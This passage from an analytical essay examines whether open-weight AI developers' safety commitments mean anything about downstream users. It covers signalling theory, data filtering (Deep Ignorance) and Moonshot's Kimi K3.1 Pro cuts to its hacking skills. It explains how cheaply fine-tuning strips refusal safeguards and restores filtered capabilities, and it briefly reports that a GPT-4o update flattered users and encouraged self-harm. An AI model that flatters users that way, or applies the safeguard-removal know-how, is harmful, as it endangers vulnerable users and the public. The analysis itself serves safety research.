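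*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes how the blockchain network Idena tried to enforce one account per person. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve six puzzles within the same two minutes. The shared time slot addresses Douceur's objection to separate tests, because a person can't easily sit several at once. From August 2019 to May 2022, bots failed to create fake accounts, and Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate from anecdotal evidence that even an exceptional person could manage only two or three accounts.

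But members earned between $2 and $14 each time they passed the tests, which was enough to create a market. Operators, whom Ohlhaver and colleagues call "puppeteers", paid people to keep passing the tests and hand over control of their accounts. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. Idena had made outright sales difficult by locking up 20% of each account's earnings. A seller could withdraw that money after the sale, which would also cancel the account's verified status, so buying was risky. Renting avoided this problem because the operator kept paying the original person. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, so the paper probably doesn't exaggerate the network's failure.

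*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same point about personhood checks in general. They control admission and work only to the extent that people can't resell or share their credentials and automated agents can't generate them. If people can rent credentials, someone with a bad record can pay for a clean identity, much as they would pay an entry fee. Idena's small rewards suggest that the price could be low.

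The European Union is introducing a much larger system. Porcelli (2026) explains in *Clear Human Web* that every member state must offer residents a digital identity wallet by December 2026. Each wallet contains identity data unique to its holder within that state, and must be able to create a pseudonym for a particular service. According to *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (III)*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), services can't refuse these pseudonyms unless the law requires it.

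This does not yet give each person one unreplaceable pseudonym. Porcelli notes that the current design lets a user hold several pseudonyms at the same service and delete them, so a service can't enforce a limit. *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (2025) lists multiple pseudonyms per service as a goal. Having several pseudonyms helps users keep parts of their lives separate, but it also allows a banned user to return as a newcomer. EU planners have kept a limited version as a long-term requirement.

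### Privacy and the power of issuers

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, argues in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025) that the rule of one identity per person threatens privacy and exposes people to coercion, even when the cryptography reveals nothing else about them. Someone who now has separate accounts for work, politics and health might have to do everything under one account. If an employer or official then forces them to reveal that account, they have no other to fall back on.

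In Buterin's theoretical ideal, *N* identities would cost *N*². Two would cost 4 and a thousand would cost a million, so ordinary people could have a few but nobody could afford a large number. Buterin admits that this is difficult to achieve. One obstacle is that setting the price of a person's next identity requires knowing how many they already have, which an anonymous system is designed to hide.

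Digital identity wallets create privacy risks of their own. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns in its *TechDispatch on Digital Identity Wallets* (2025) that anyone who can link a user's transactions could profile that user. The digital rights group epicenter.works objected to an earlier EU design that might have let a "pseudonym provider" connect pseudonyms to legal identities and that let law enforcement do so after the fact.

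Credential issuers also have considerable power. Under Porcelli's proposal, a dishonest issuer could approve machines as people at every site that trusts it, until those sites stop accepting that issuer. A state could prevent someone from renewing their credentials by revoking the identity data behind them. According to BeInCrypto, Buterin is also concerned that government documents don't cover stateless people and that hostile governments could invent identities. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers so that people don't depend on one, but a person may then be able to collect a credential from each.

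### How well the game fits people who publish derivatives

Several of the game's assumptions fit uploaders of open-weight models fairly well. An uploader can start again under another name, the population is large, and mistakes are common because even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a safeguard. An uploader who wants people to keep downloading their models has a reputation to protect, as a veteran does in the game. If each person had one pseudonym that they couldn't replace, a hosting site could remove a dangerous derivative and stop the same person from returning under a new name. The developer's reputation can't serve this purpose, because an uploader doesn't lose it by misbehaving.

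The assumption that a public record shows every defection is much less realistic, because a person who runs a modified model on their own computer leaves no such record. If others notice only one defection in ten, the entry fee must be ten times as high, or about 11.1. An honest player can expect only 10 from a lifetime of perfect cooperation, so no honest player would join.

In the game, defection also hurts another player, and the other players respond. The person who downloads a derivative, however, may get what they wanted while the harm falls on an outsider, such as a hospital whose computers they attack. An uploader who reliably supplies models that don't refuse requests has treated every downloader well. A permanent pseudonym might help that uploader build a following.

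In the game, a single defection always gains the player 1, but in reality the gain has no such limit. If it were 50, the fee would have to be about 56, far more than an honest player could recover. A criminal who expects to extort millions would pay any fee that hobbyists and researchers could afford.

Friedman and Resnick assume that players don't know when they will leave, and acknowledge that players who choose when to leave may defect just before they go. Someone who wants a model for one attack doesn't plan to come back, so they don't care whether a second name is expensive or impossible to get.

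## The view that a developer's signal stops at the developer

Unlike a one-off attacker, an established developer has a name it expects to keep using, so its commitments can be good evidence about the developer itself. A sceptic can accept this and still hold that they are not evidence about anyone else, because the developer's care has no bearing on who downloads its model.

### Four kinds of cost

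*Decoding Intentions*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the theory of costly signals to governments and AI companies. It classifies signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Quek (2020) developed this classification for relations between states in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

| | Same cost whatever the sender does later | Cost depends on what the sender does later |
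|---|---|---|
| Sender pays now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| Sender pays later | Instalment cost | Tied hands |

Publishing a model's weights weakens any commitment that relies on controlling the model afterwards. It has much less effect on a signal that the developer has already spent money to send.

A developer ties its hands when it makes a public promise that it would suffer for breaking. It might, for example, promise to withhold any model that gives useful help with biological weapons in a specified test. The promise concerns a decision the developer still controls. Z.ai has taken a step in this direction with *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidelines it wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise. The framework adopts "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes in areas such as cyber offence. It also recommends that open-weight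 developers set the triggers in their pre-release tests more conservatively than other developers do. Critics could point to this document if Z.ai released a model that crossed those lines.

A promise to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous is worth much less from an open-weight developer, which can take down only its own copy. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not have recalled in the same way.

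A sunk cost is one the sender has already paid and cannot recover, such as the cost of filtering hazardous material out of training data. Publication doesn't weaken this signal, since the developer has nothing left to do. But the signal may already be weak. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. If the training cost $100 million, a careless developer could appear careful for under $1 million. The method also discarded many harmless documents, and the developer may lose more from the resulting damage to the model than from the computing.

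*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, describes another weakness of sunk costs. An aggressive state has even more to gain from seeming restrained than a restrained one does, so it will incur the same sunk cost and attack later. Likewise, a developer that mainly wants to avoid regulation might spend as much on a reputation for safety as one that cares about safety. The sunk cost also gives neither developer a reason to behave well afterwards.

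Instalment costs fall due later, as they would if a developer promised to spend three years testing its published model against new attacks and releasing corrected versions. Quek's example is a military base abroad, which has to be maintained for years. If dismantling the base costs more than maintaining it, observers can count on the payments. A safety team is easier to disband, so the developer may also have to tie its hands to make the instalments credible. Even if it pays them all, its corrections only work if downstream developers choose to adopt them, as Tse and colleagues point out, and somebody who wants the flaw will keep the old version.

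With reducible costs, the sender pays now but can recover some of the money by keeping its word. Patell and Guest suggest placing assets in escrow. An open-weight developer could deposit $10 million with an independent trustee, who would return it in stages as the developer published the tests and corrections it had promised. This still works after the weights are released because it depends on the developer's own conduct.

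In Quek's experiments, reducible costs were also the only kind that made a sender more credible even when they were low, while the other three kinds helped only when they were high. The experiments concerned international politics, and they measured whether people believed a signal, not whether they were right to. Still, they give a developer some reason to prefer a refundable deposit to an expensive gesture.

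### What observers can learn about the developer

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, takes a broader view of signals, in which anything a developer visibly does, or conspicuously fails to do, can be evidence of whether its work benefits society. For example, a company might publish a good score on one safety measure and omit its poor scores on related ones. The published score would be accurate, but readers who assumed the company had disclosed everything relevant would be misled.

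Rosenstock considers published ethical principles useless on their own as a guide to what a company will do. The employees who wrote them may be sincere, but the company's behaviour depends on the pressures it faces. Signals that are hard to fake are a better guide. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows the agility it would use to escape, whereas a harmless frog can copy the bright colours of a poisonous one. Publishing weights is somewhat like the gazelle's leap, because outsiders can examine the model directly and a developer that lies about the model's behaviour runs a real risk of exposure.

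Making an easily faked signal expensive can deter dishonest senders, provided that honest ones can afford it. But rewarding any signal may make it less informative. If hosting sites promoted models with high refusal rates on a standard list of harmful requests, developers would train their models on that list. The refusal rate would then be a weaker guide to how a model handles other requests.

Rosenstock also draws on earlier modelling in which apologies can sustain cooperation if they are costly or hard to fake. Apologies work only if the players meet the same partners often enough for an apology to affect what happens next. Developers that release one model after another come reasonably close to meeting this condition, but a person who downloads one file and never returns doesn't meet it.

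Evidence about a developer can also go out of date. Standard models of signalling assume that the hidden type is fixed, but a developer's leaders leave and its priorities change, even though a file it has published stays the same. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) illustrates it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who co-authored the CSET report, described a pause by OpenAI as a positive sign. But several of the company's safety leaders had recently left, and according to Axios there was no assurance that it would allow itself enough time in future.

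### Why beliefs about strangers stay the same

The sceptical argument has three steps:

1. A signal changes beliefs about its sender. Suppose that half of 200 developers are careful and half are careless. Careful developers make a certain costly commitment 90% of the time, and careless ones make it 10% of the time. The commitment then comes from 90 careful developers and 10 careless ones. An observer who sees a developer make it should raise their belief that the developer is careful from 50% to 90%.
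2. Anyone may download the model. Suppose that 1% of downloaders are malicious, whether the developer is careful or careless and whether or not it has made the commitment.
3. To judge a random downloader, the observer combines these figures. There is a 90% chance that the developer is careful, in which case 1% of downloaders are malicious, and a 10% chance that it is careless, in which case the figure is also 1%. The answer is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 1% = 1%, as it was before the commitment.

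A stronger signal wouldn't change this. Even if the observer became certain that the developer was careful, the answer would still be 1%.

The same reasoning applies to competence. Rosenstock adopts the philosopher Karen Jones's account of trustworthiness, in which a trustworthy person is competent at the task and treats being counted on as a compelling reason to do it. A hospital that uses a derivative model is counting on whoever made it. That person may not know the hospital exists, and the original developer's skill is no evidence that the derivative's maker is competent.

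The weak point is the assumption that careful and careless developers attract the same downloaders. If 0.5% of the people who download careful developers' models were malicious, compared with 1.5% for careless developers, the observer's initial estimate would still be 1%, but the commitment would now lower it to 0.6%.

The argument holds only if careful and careless developers attract the same people and the commitment itself makes no difference. But a careless developer that filtered its training data purely for show has still filtered it, and that may affect what people can do with the model.

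### How a commitment could affect downstream actors

A commitment could work through selection, by changing who downloads the model. Suppose 10 of 1,000 downloaders are malicious and the commitment leads eight of them to go elsewhere. That leaves two among 992, so the malicious share falls from 1% to about 0.2%. An observer would then have good reason to worry less about a random downloader of this model.

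But the share can also fall without any malicious people leaving. If the commitment instead attracts 1,000 more honest users, the share halves to 0.5%, but there are still ten malicious people. The eight who left in the earlier example may have switched to another developer's model, in which case the public is safer only if they find that model less useful.

Some evidence suggests that people who want models without safeguards prefer particular ones. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed, and found that a few model families accounted for a disproportionate share of their downstream use. It also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used such models, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. That figure doesn't measure the malicious share of all downloaders,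 because the sample included only applications that already used models without safeguards. The concentration of use also doesn't show that developers' commitments influenced anyone's choice, since people may have picked the models that were most capable or easiest to run.

A malicious person also has little reason to care whether a developer is sincere. They are more likely to go elsewhere if the model becomes riskier to use or less useful to them. So a commitment will often have to do more than show sincerity to change who uses the model.

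One such effect is on incentives. Suppose that misusing a model is worth $1,000 to someone, and the developer has credibly promised to seek $20,000 from anyone who does it. If there is a 1% chance that the developer can identify and successfully sue them, their expected loss is only $200. At 10%, it is $2,000, which is enough to deter them. Even 1% may be optimistic because, as Tse and colleagues explain, a developer can't trace a particular misuse to its source once the model is released.

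A commitment can also affect what people are able to do. Suppose that filtering removes knowledge from a model and that only two of the ten malicious downloaders have the skill and money to restore it. The chance that a random downloader is malicious remains 1%, but the chance that they are both malicious and able to use the model for harm falls to 0.2%, so there is less need to trust them.

The sceptical argument is weakest here, although the commitment no longer works as a signal. The filter limits what people can do even if the developer installed it cynically, cheaply or in secret. Observers who want to know whether it works should test the file instead of asking how much the developer spent. Patell and Guest similarly distinguish signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which make a later abuse very difficult or impossible. They caution that anyone with access to the weights can cheaply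 undo standard refusal training. Filtering has been more durable in some areas of science.

### Why a low average can mislead

An adopter who picks one derivative may be content if only one modifier in a thousand is malicious, but the risk to the public depends on everyone who has the model. If 5,000 people download it and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being malicious, the probability that all of them are harmless is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%. There is therefore about a 99% chance of at least one malicious downloader, and the average number would be five.

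If a commitment drove away 80% of malicious downloaders, as in the selection example, the probability would still be 63%. It would fall to 5% only if no more than about one downloader in 100,000 were malicious.

Popular models reach far more than 5,000 people. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. One person or automated system may download a model many times, so 3 million downloads does not mean 3 million people. But if 3 million different people had downloaded it, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of being malicious, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one was.

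The 99% probability depends on the assumption of independence. If people arrive in groups of ten, and the members of each group are either all malicious or all harmless, 5,000 people form 500 groups. With one group in a thousand malicious, the probability of at least one malicious downloader falls to 39%. The expected number of malicious downloaders is still five, because any who come arrive at least ten at a time.

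How much this matters depends on the harm. If each malicious person can send some spam, the public should care how many there are, and a fall from ten to two is a large improvement. If a single person could carry out an attack with terrible results, the public should care most about whether there are any malicious people at all. One person also matters more because others can redistribute a harmful version once somebody has made it, as Tse and colleagues note, so a single skilled modifier may equip many people who could not have made it themselves.

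The same numbers limit what a developer can signal with a deposit. Suppose it agrees to forfeit its $10 million if anyone misuses the model, and that every malicious downloader succeeds in misusing it. With 5,000 downloaders, a careful developer would lose the money 99% of the time. A careless developer would lose it about as often, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by their willingness to make the deposit, just as an employer couldn't tell applicants apart by schooling that costs them all the same. The deposit is informative only if its return depends on something the developer controls.

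### Where the comparison with DAOs breaks down

The sceptical argument also partly applies to DAOs. A large treasury is no evidence that someone who joined this morning is honest, but DAOs have more ways of influencing newcomers once they join.

| | DAOs | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting names | Workers have reason to keep a pseudonym, because their record helps them find more work | Uploaders may keep a name, but people who only run or privately modify a model don't need one |
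| Visible history | The ledger shows payments, token holdings and many votes | The hosting site shows uploads, but private use leaves no public record |
| Something to forfeit | Locked tokens, a say over the treasury and access to paid tasks | A following on the hosting site, for uploaders who have one |
| Power to exclude | Anyone may buy tokens, but the DAO can refuse to give someone work | The hosting site can remove a file or an account, but nobody can take back a downloaded copy |
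| What a copier can take | The code, without the treasury or the members | The whole working model |

The left-hand column describes a DAO that works well. Members can abandon their pseudonyms, as the founder of SushiSwap showed, and a few large holders may control the treasury. Even so, a DAO doesn't have to know a newcomer's type in advance, because it can give the person a small task, check the result and withhold payment if the work is bad.

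An open-weight developer hands over everything at the start. Someone who copies a DAO's code and leaves gives up their say over its treasury, but a downloaded model works just as well if its user never deals with the developer again.

### Shared reputations and shared debts

People nevertheless often judge strangers by the groups they belong to. A buyer may trust a make of car without knowing who assembled it. If a car company's reputation can give buyers reason to trust an unknown worker, the sceptic has to explain why a developer's reputation can't do the same for an unknown downloader.

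*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) models when such judgments are reasonable. Suppose that of every 100 people in a trade, 30 are always honest, 10 always cheat and 60 do whatever pays. Then 90 of them will behave well if honesty pays, but only 30 will if it doesn't. A stranger from this trade deserves much more trust when honesty pays, even though the people are the same. The published version (Tirole, 1996) traces a group's reputation to its history and not to any trait its members share.

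Whether opportunists stay honest depends on how likely customers are to learn about past cheating. In a simple case of Tirole's model, a trusted worker earns 10 per period, a distrusted one earns 4, and cheating brings in another 2. Workers value a gain in the next period at 90% of the same gain now. If each new customer has a 50% chance of learning that a worker has cheated before, a cheat can expect to lose 0.9 × 50% × (10 − 4) = 2.7 per period, which is more than the gain of 2, so the 60 opportunists stay honest. If the chance is only 20%, the expected loss falls to 1.08 and they cheat. They also cheat if customers never find out, because the expected loss is then zero.

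Car buyers don't know anything about individual workers, but the manufacturer does, and it can dismiss the bad ones. Tirole concludes that a firm could not build a reputation for quality if it didn't observe its workers' conduct either. Someone has to see at least some of what individuals do and be able to exclude those who behave badly.

People who downloaded the same model meet neither condition, because their private use is hidden and nobody can expel them. An opportunist among them loses nothing if the model gets a bad reputation. Uploaders on a hosting site are closer to Tirole's workers, because other people can test their files and the site can remove them.

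Tirole also finds that a bad collective reputation can outlast the people who caused it. After a single period of widespread cheating, customers may remain so suspicious that opportunistic newcomers see no point in being honest, so the suspicion persists. If a model becomes known for abusive derivatives, people who modify it honestly could face the same suspicion.

Group lending is a different way for one person to vouch for another. In *Group lending, local information and peer selection*, Ghatak (1999) considers villagers with no collateral. The villagers know whose projects are risky, but the bank doesn't. The bank lets them choose partners and makes each one pay extra if their own project succeeds and their partner's fails.

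Suppose this extra payment is $10, safe projects succeed 90% of the time and risky ones 50%. Having a safe partner instead of a risky one saves a safe borrower 10 × 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.5) = $3.60 on average. It saves a risky borrower only $2, because she is more likely to fail herself and then owes nothing. A risky borrower would therefore offer a safe one at most $2 to be her partner, which is less than the $3.60 the safe one would lose, so safe borrowers pair with each other. The bank thus charges riskier borrowers more without knowing who they are, since successful risky borrowers can expect to pay $5 for their partners' failures and successful safe borrowers only $1.

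In this case, trust does pass from one person to another. If the bank learns that one borrower is safe, it can infer that her partner probably is too. The inference works because she knew and chose her partner, and would have to pay if she chose badly. A developer that publishes its weights doesn't know or choose the downloaders, and usually isn't penalized for the harm they do.

Even in lending, Ghatak describes the evidence comparing group loans with ordinary loans as mixed, although groups of similar people from the same village who had chosen one another tended to do better. *Assortative Matching, Adverse Selection, and Group Lending*, a 2006 note, reviews later theory and reports that the sorting can reverse if the lender also threatens to refuse new loans to a group that defaults, so that safe borrowers pair up with risky ones.

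A developer could create similar conditions for a few commercial partners, as Moonshot might for Cursor. If the developer investigated a partner's safety practices, endorsed its derivative by name and agreed to pay part of the damages if that derivative caused harm, the developer's trustworthiness would be evidence about the partner. It would still not be evidence about people who downloaded the same weights without such an agreement.

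## The view that a commitment can be built into the weights

If a model has never learned how to do something dangerous, nobody who downloads it can get help with that task from it unless they first add the knowledge. A developer's commitment to leave such knowledge out is compatible with the sceptical argument, because it limits what people can do with the model whether or not they or the developer deserve trust. It can protect the public even if every malicious downloader keeps a copy, as long as none of them can restore the missing capability.

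Somebody may be able to restore what the developer removed, so the view depends on safeguards that are durable, meaning they still work after others have modified the model. People can usually remove safeguards added after the main stage of training, and they need few resources to do it. Safeguards built in during the main stage offer the best hope of lasting longer.

### Filtering the training data

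Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text and acquires most of its knowledge. Later training mostly shapes how the model uses that knowledge, for example by teaching it to refuse certain requests. A model that refuses a request may still contain the knowledge needed to answer it, so anyone who removes the refusal gains access to that knowledge. Data filtering deletes the documents containing such knowledge before the model can learn from them.

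In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this produces a durable safeguard. They tried to keep a model ignorant of subjects related to biological weapons. For safety, they measured its knowledge with a harmless stand-in, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and laboratory methods. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to know the more dangerous material.

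Their filter has two stages:

1. A keyword search looks for terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in. This settles the matter for about 92% of the pretraining documents at almost no cost.
2. A classifier, a small model that sorts text, reads the documents that the search has flagged and judges what they are about. A news story that merely mentions a pathogen can then stay, while a technical paper goes.

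The classifier used about 0.83% of the computing that went into training the model. In pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues didn't use it and deleted every document the keyword search had flagged, about one in twelve. They used the classifier for one model in a shorter final phase, where it kept nearly half of the flagged documents from being deleted.

They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on the unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions. The models were otherwise alike, so any large difference between them should come from the filter. Companies that mention filtering rarely offer a comparison like this.

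Guessing on the multiple-choice questions gives a score of 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects and common-sense reasoning, although O'Brien and colleagues warn that deleting so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

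### What the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the models would regain the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the excluded subjects for 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning the material afterward. By this measure, they were more than ten times as durable as models whose developers had added safeguards later.

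The filtered models also held up when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on ordinary encyclopedia text. Their scores on the biology questions didn't change, while the leading safeguard of the kind added later quickly stopped working. This is an advantage because people who modify a filtered model with good intentions have much less to break by accident.

Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a particular scientific paper, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. A second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes text on the unwanted subjects, prevented this in unmodified models. No combination of safeguards worked once the tester both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

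How serious this is depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who can find the right paper could also read it without the model's help. But experts are better than novices at finding and using technical papers, and a model trained on the subject may likewise be more useful with a search engine than one that wasn't. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

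O'Brien and colleagues also had another language model rewrite the biology documents to contain false information, then trained their own models on the altered documents. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the questions they were supposed to fail. A developer that copied this method would spend more on safety without making its model safer.

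All of these results come from small models that can't compete even with other open models of their size. The models weren't trained as chatbots, and the tests covered factual recall, which is only part of what a weapons project would need. O'Brien and colleagues also ran the attacks on their own models. Others might find stronger attacks, and they can try because the models are published.

### Where filtering has worked less well

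According to Casper and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues found that filtering was ineffective in a much more capable model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it, so nobody can compare the two cases to find out why the results differed.

Size is one possible reason, since larger models tend to learn more from each example and may learn from the few documents that get past the filter what a small model would miss. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question. It is also expensive to investigate, because a developer may not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long training run, and then has to start again.

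The gpt-oss result deserves a good deal of weight because models like gpt-oss pose a greater risk to the public than a 6.9-billion-parameter model does. *Deep Ignorance* has the better experiment, with a published filter and an unfiltered model for comparison. Filtering can evidently work, but a developer's statement that it filtered the data is weak evidence that the filter worked.

Success also seems to depend on how broad a subject the developer is trying to remove. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can give durable protection, whereas filtering out a narrow scientific topic doesn't. They don't settle on an explanation, but part of it may be that models can piece together facts from hints scattered across their training data, and a narrow filter leaves many of those hints in place.

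Filtering has also done poorly against rude or harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities, meaning tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. A laboratory method consists of precise facts that appear in few documents, so a model that hasn't seen them can't easily guess them, whereas rudeness requires no rare facts. A model may even need some examples of harmful behaviour to recognise it and refuse. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the results reasonably well.

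In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) draw a similar contrast between complex harms, such as help with weapons, and simpler ones, such as offensive text. They add that strong coding skills are valuable to honest customers but also useful for attacking computers. A company that wants to sell a programming assistant can leave virology papers out of the training data, but not programming.

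### Training a model to resist changes

A developer that has already finished pretraining can instead try tamper-resistant training, which changes the model so that later attempts to teach it harmful behaviour work badly. Some methods simulate those attempts during training and reward the model for withstanding them.

Casper and colleagues note that the inventors of these methods often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of models, the best withstand only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. This large gap between developers' tests and independent ones is a reason to discount any safeguard that only its developer has tested, including data filtering.

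Developers can also do worst-case testing, in which they fine-tune a copy of the model for harm before release and measure what it can then do. This is the relevant test for the public because the most dangerous downloader will modify the model. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

A worst-case test shows only the minimum an attacker could achieve, because the next attacker may have a better method or better data. There is also no standard way to run one, so a developer could choose a weak attack and report that its safeguard survived.

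Still, publishing a worst-case test could work as a costly signal of the developer's care. Once the weights are out, anyone can repeat the test with a stronger attack. A developer whose safeguard is superficial therefore risks more embarrassment by publishing a good result than one whose safeguard is sound. That difference exists only if outsiders repeat the tests, which takes money and computing power. Very few of the millions of models on Hugging Face will get that much attention.

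### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried filtering hacking material out of the training data for a leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its announcement on the Kimi blog describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot had noticed that the model was getting better at breaking into software as this training increased. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

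The company then measured the effect with its own test. The model receives the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives four scores from this test:

| Model | Share of tasks solved | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
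|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The released model failed 19% of tasks, twice the unfiltered build's 9.5%. But it was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, K3. The unfiltered build improved on K3 by 57.2 percentage points, and the cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

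Even that may overstate what is known. The smallest test that could produce all four scores has 21 tasks. Moonshot may have used more, but if it used 21, the whole effect of the filtering is a difference of two tasks, which could easily be luck.

Either the model learned most of what it needed for hacking from ordinary coding practice, or the filter missed a good deal of security material. The first explanation would be worse for this approach, because a better filter wouldn't help. It also seems more likely, because coding and hacking have so much in common.

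#### What the cuts cost Moonshot

Moonshot gave up some performance on one kind of task, but no published figure shows how much. The released model came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, so it can't have lost much as a programming assistant. Without the unfiltered build's score on the same test, outsiders can't tell whether it lost anything. Some of the loss falls on honest users. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations inspect old software for flaws, and a model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably somewhat worse at this work too.

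Moonshot may also have gained from the cuts. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that a week earlier China had proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malicious software. The timing makes the announcement weaker evidence of care, though it doesn't show that regulation was the company's motive.

#### What outsiders could check

Until the weights became available on 4 November, people could use K3.1 Pro only through Moonshot's own apps and paid service. They could test it on tasks, but they couldn't examine the weights, fine-tune the model freely, or verify the company's internal scores.

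The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had K3.1 Pro attack three simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, which makes K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest network.

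K3 had been well behind the leading models in an earlier test by UK and US government testers. According to the US standards agency NIST, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The two tests used different networks, so they don't measure how much the Kimi models improved, but they support Moonshot's own finding that the released model is very good at hacking.

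AISI also found that K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) adds that AISI ran K3.1 Pro as released but switched off the Anthropic model's safeguards. So the missing data was the only barrier between a user and K3.1 Pro's hacking skills in this test. A successful attack cost about $42.

Outsiders still can't check the 90.5% figure, which comes from a build that Moonshot could hardly publish, since doing so would release the hacking skill it was trying to withhold. Without that build for comparison, they can't tell a filtered model from one that never had much talent for hacking. Moonshot could have let an outside tester compare the two builds privately before release. Casper and colleagues also describe early cryptographic methods for proving that a model went through a particular training process, which might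 one day let a developer prove what it left out.

#### Whether a careless developer could claim the same

For now, a careless developer could make much the same claim. It could describe a filter that it barely applied. It could also train the comparison build on extra hacking material, so that the released model seemed to have lost a lot of capability. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful data, but none explained exactly what it had removed, how much, and how it had checked the result.

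By that standard Moonshot was unusually open. It also published a figure that makes its own filter look weak, which a company interested only in appearances would probably have withheld. This is some evidence that Moonshot meant what it said, although publishing the figure doesn't make the released model less capable.

#### Whether the capability returns

Moonshot's comparison and AISI's test both used the model as released, so they don't show how easily somebody could restore what the cuts removed. The biology result may not apply here. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had seen very little of the subject, so an attacker had to teach them a new field. K3.1 Pro can already solve most of the tasks in Moonshot's test and would need to learn much less. That would probably take far fewer than 10,000 steps, but this is a guess until somebody runs the experiment.

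### The price of getting the capability back

Someone who wants the missing capability can restore it or find another model that has it, and will presumably choose whichever is easier. A filter therefore protects the public only to the extent that both are difficult.

The computing needed for restoration is cheap. Each fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $136 if each chip rents for $4 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that somebody who can run a hundred steps can run several thousand more for very little money. They think the obstacle is the data. The benchmark they used and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make. They estimate that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert time, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.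 But they haven't measured how the quality of the data affects what the model relearns, and Casper and colleagues are unsure whether data is a meaningful obstacle.

However hard a built-in safeguard is to undo, only one person has to undo it if that person then shares the modified weights. A safeguard that would stop 99 attackers in 100 may therefore still fail.

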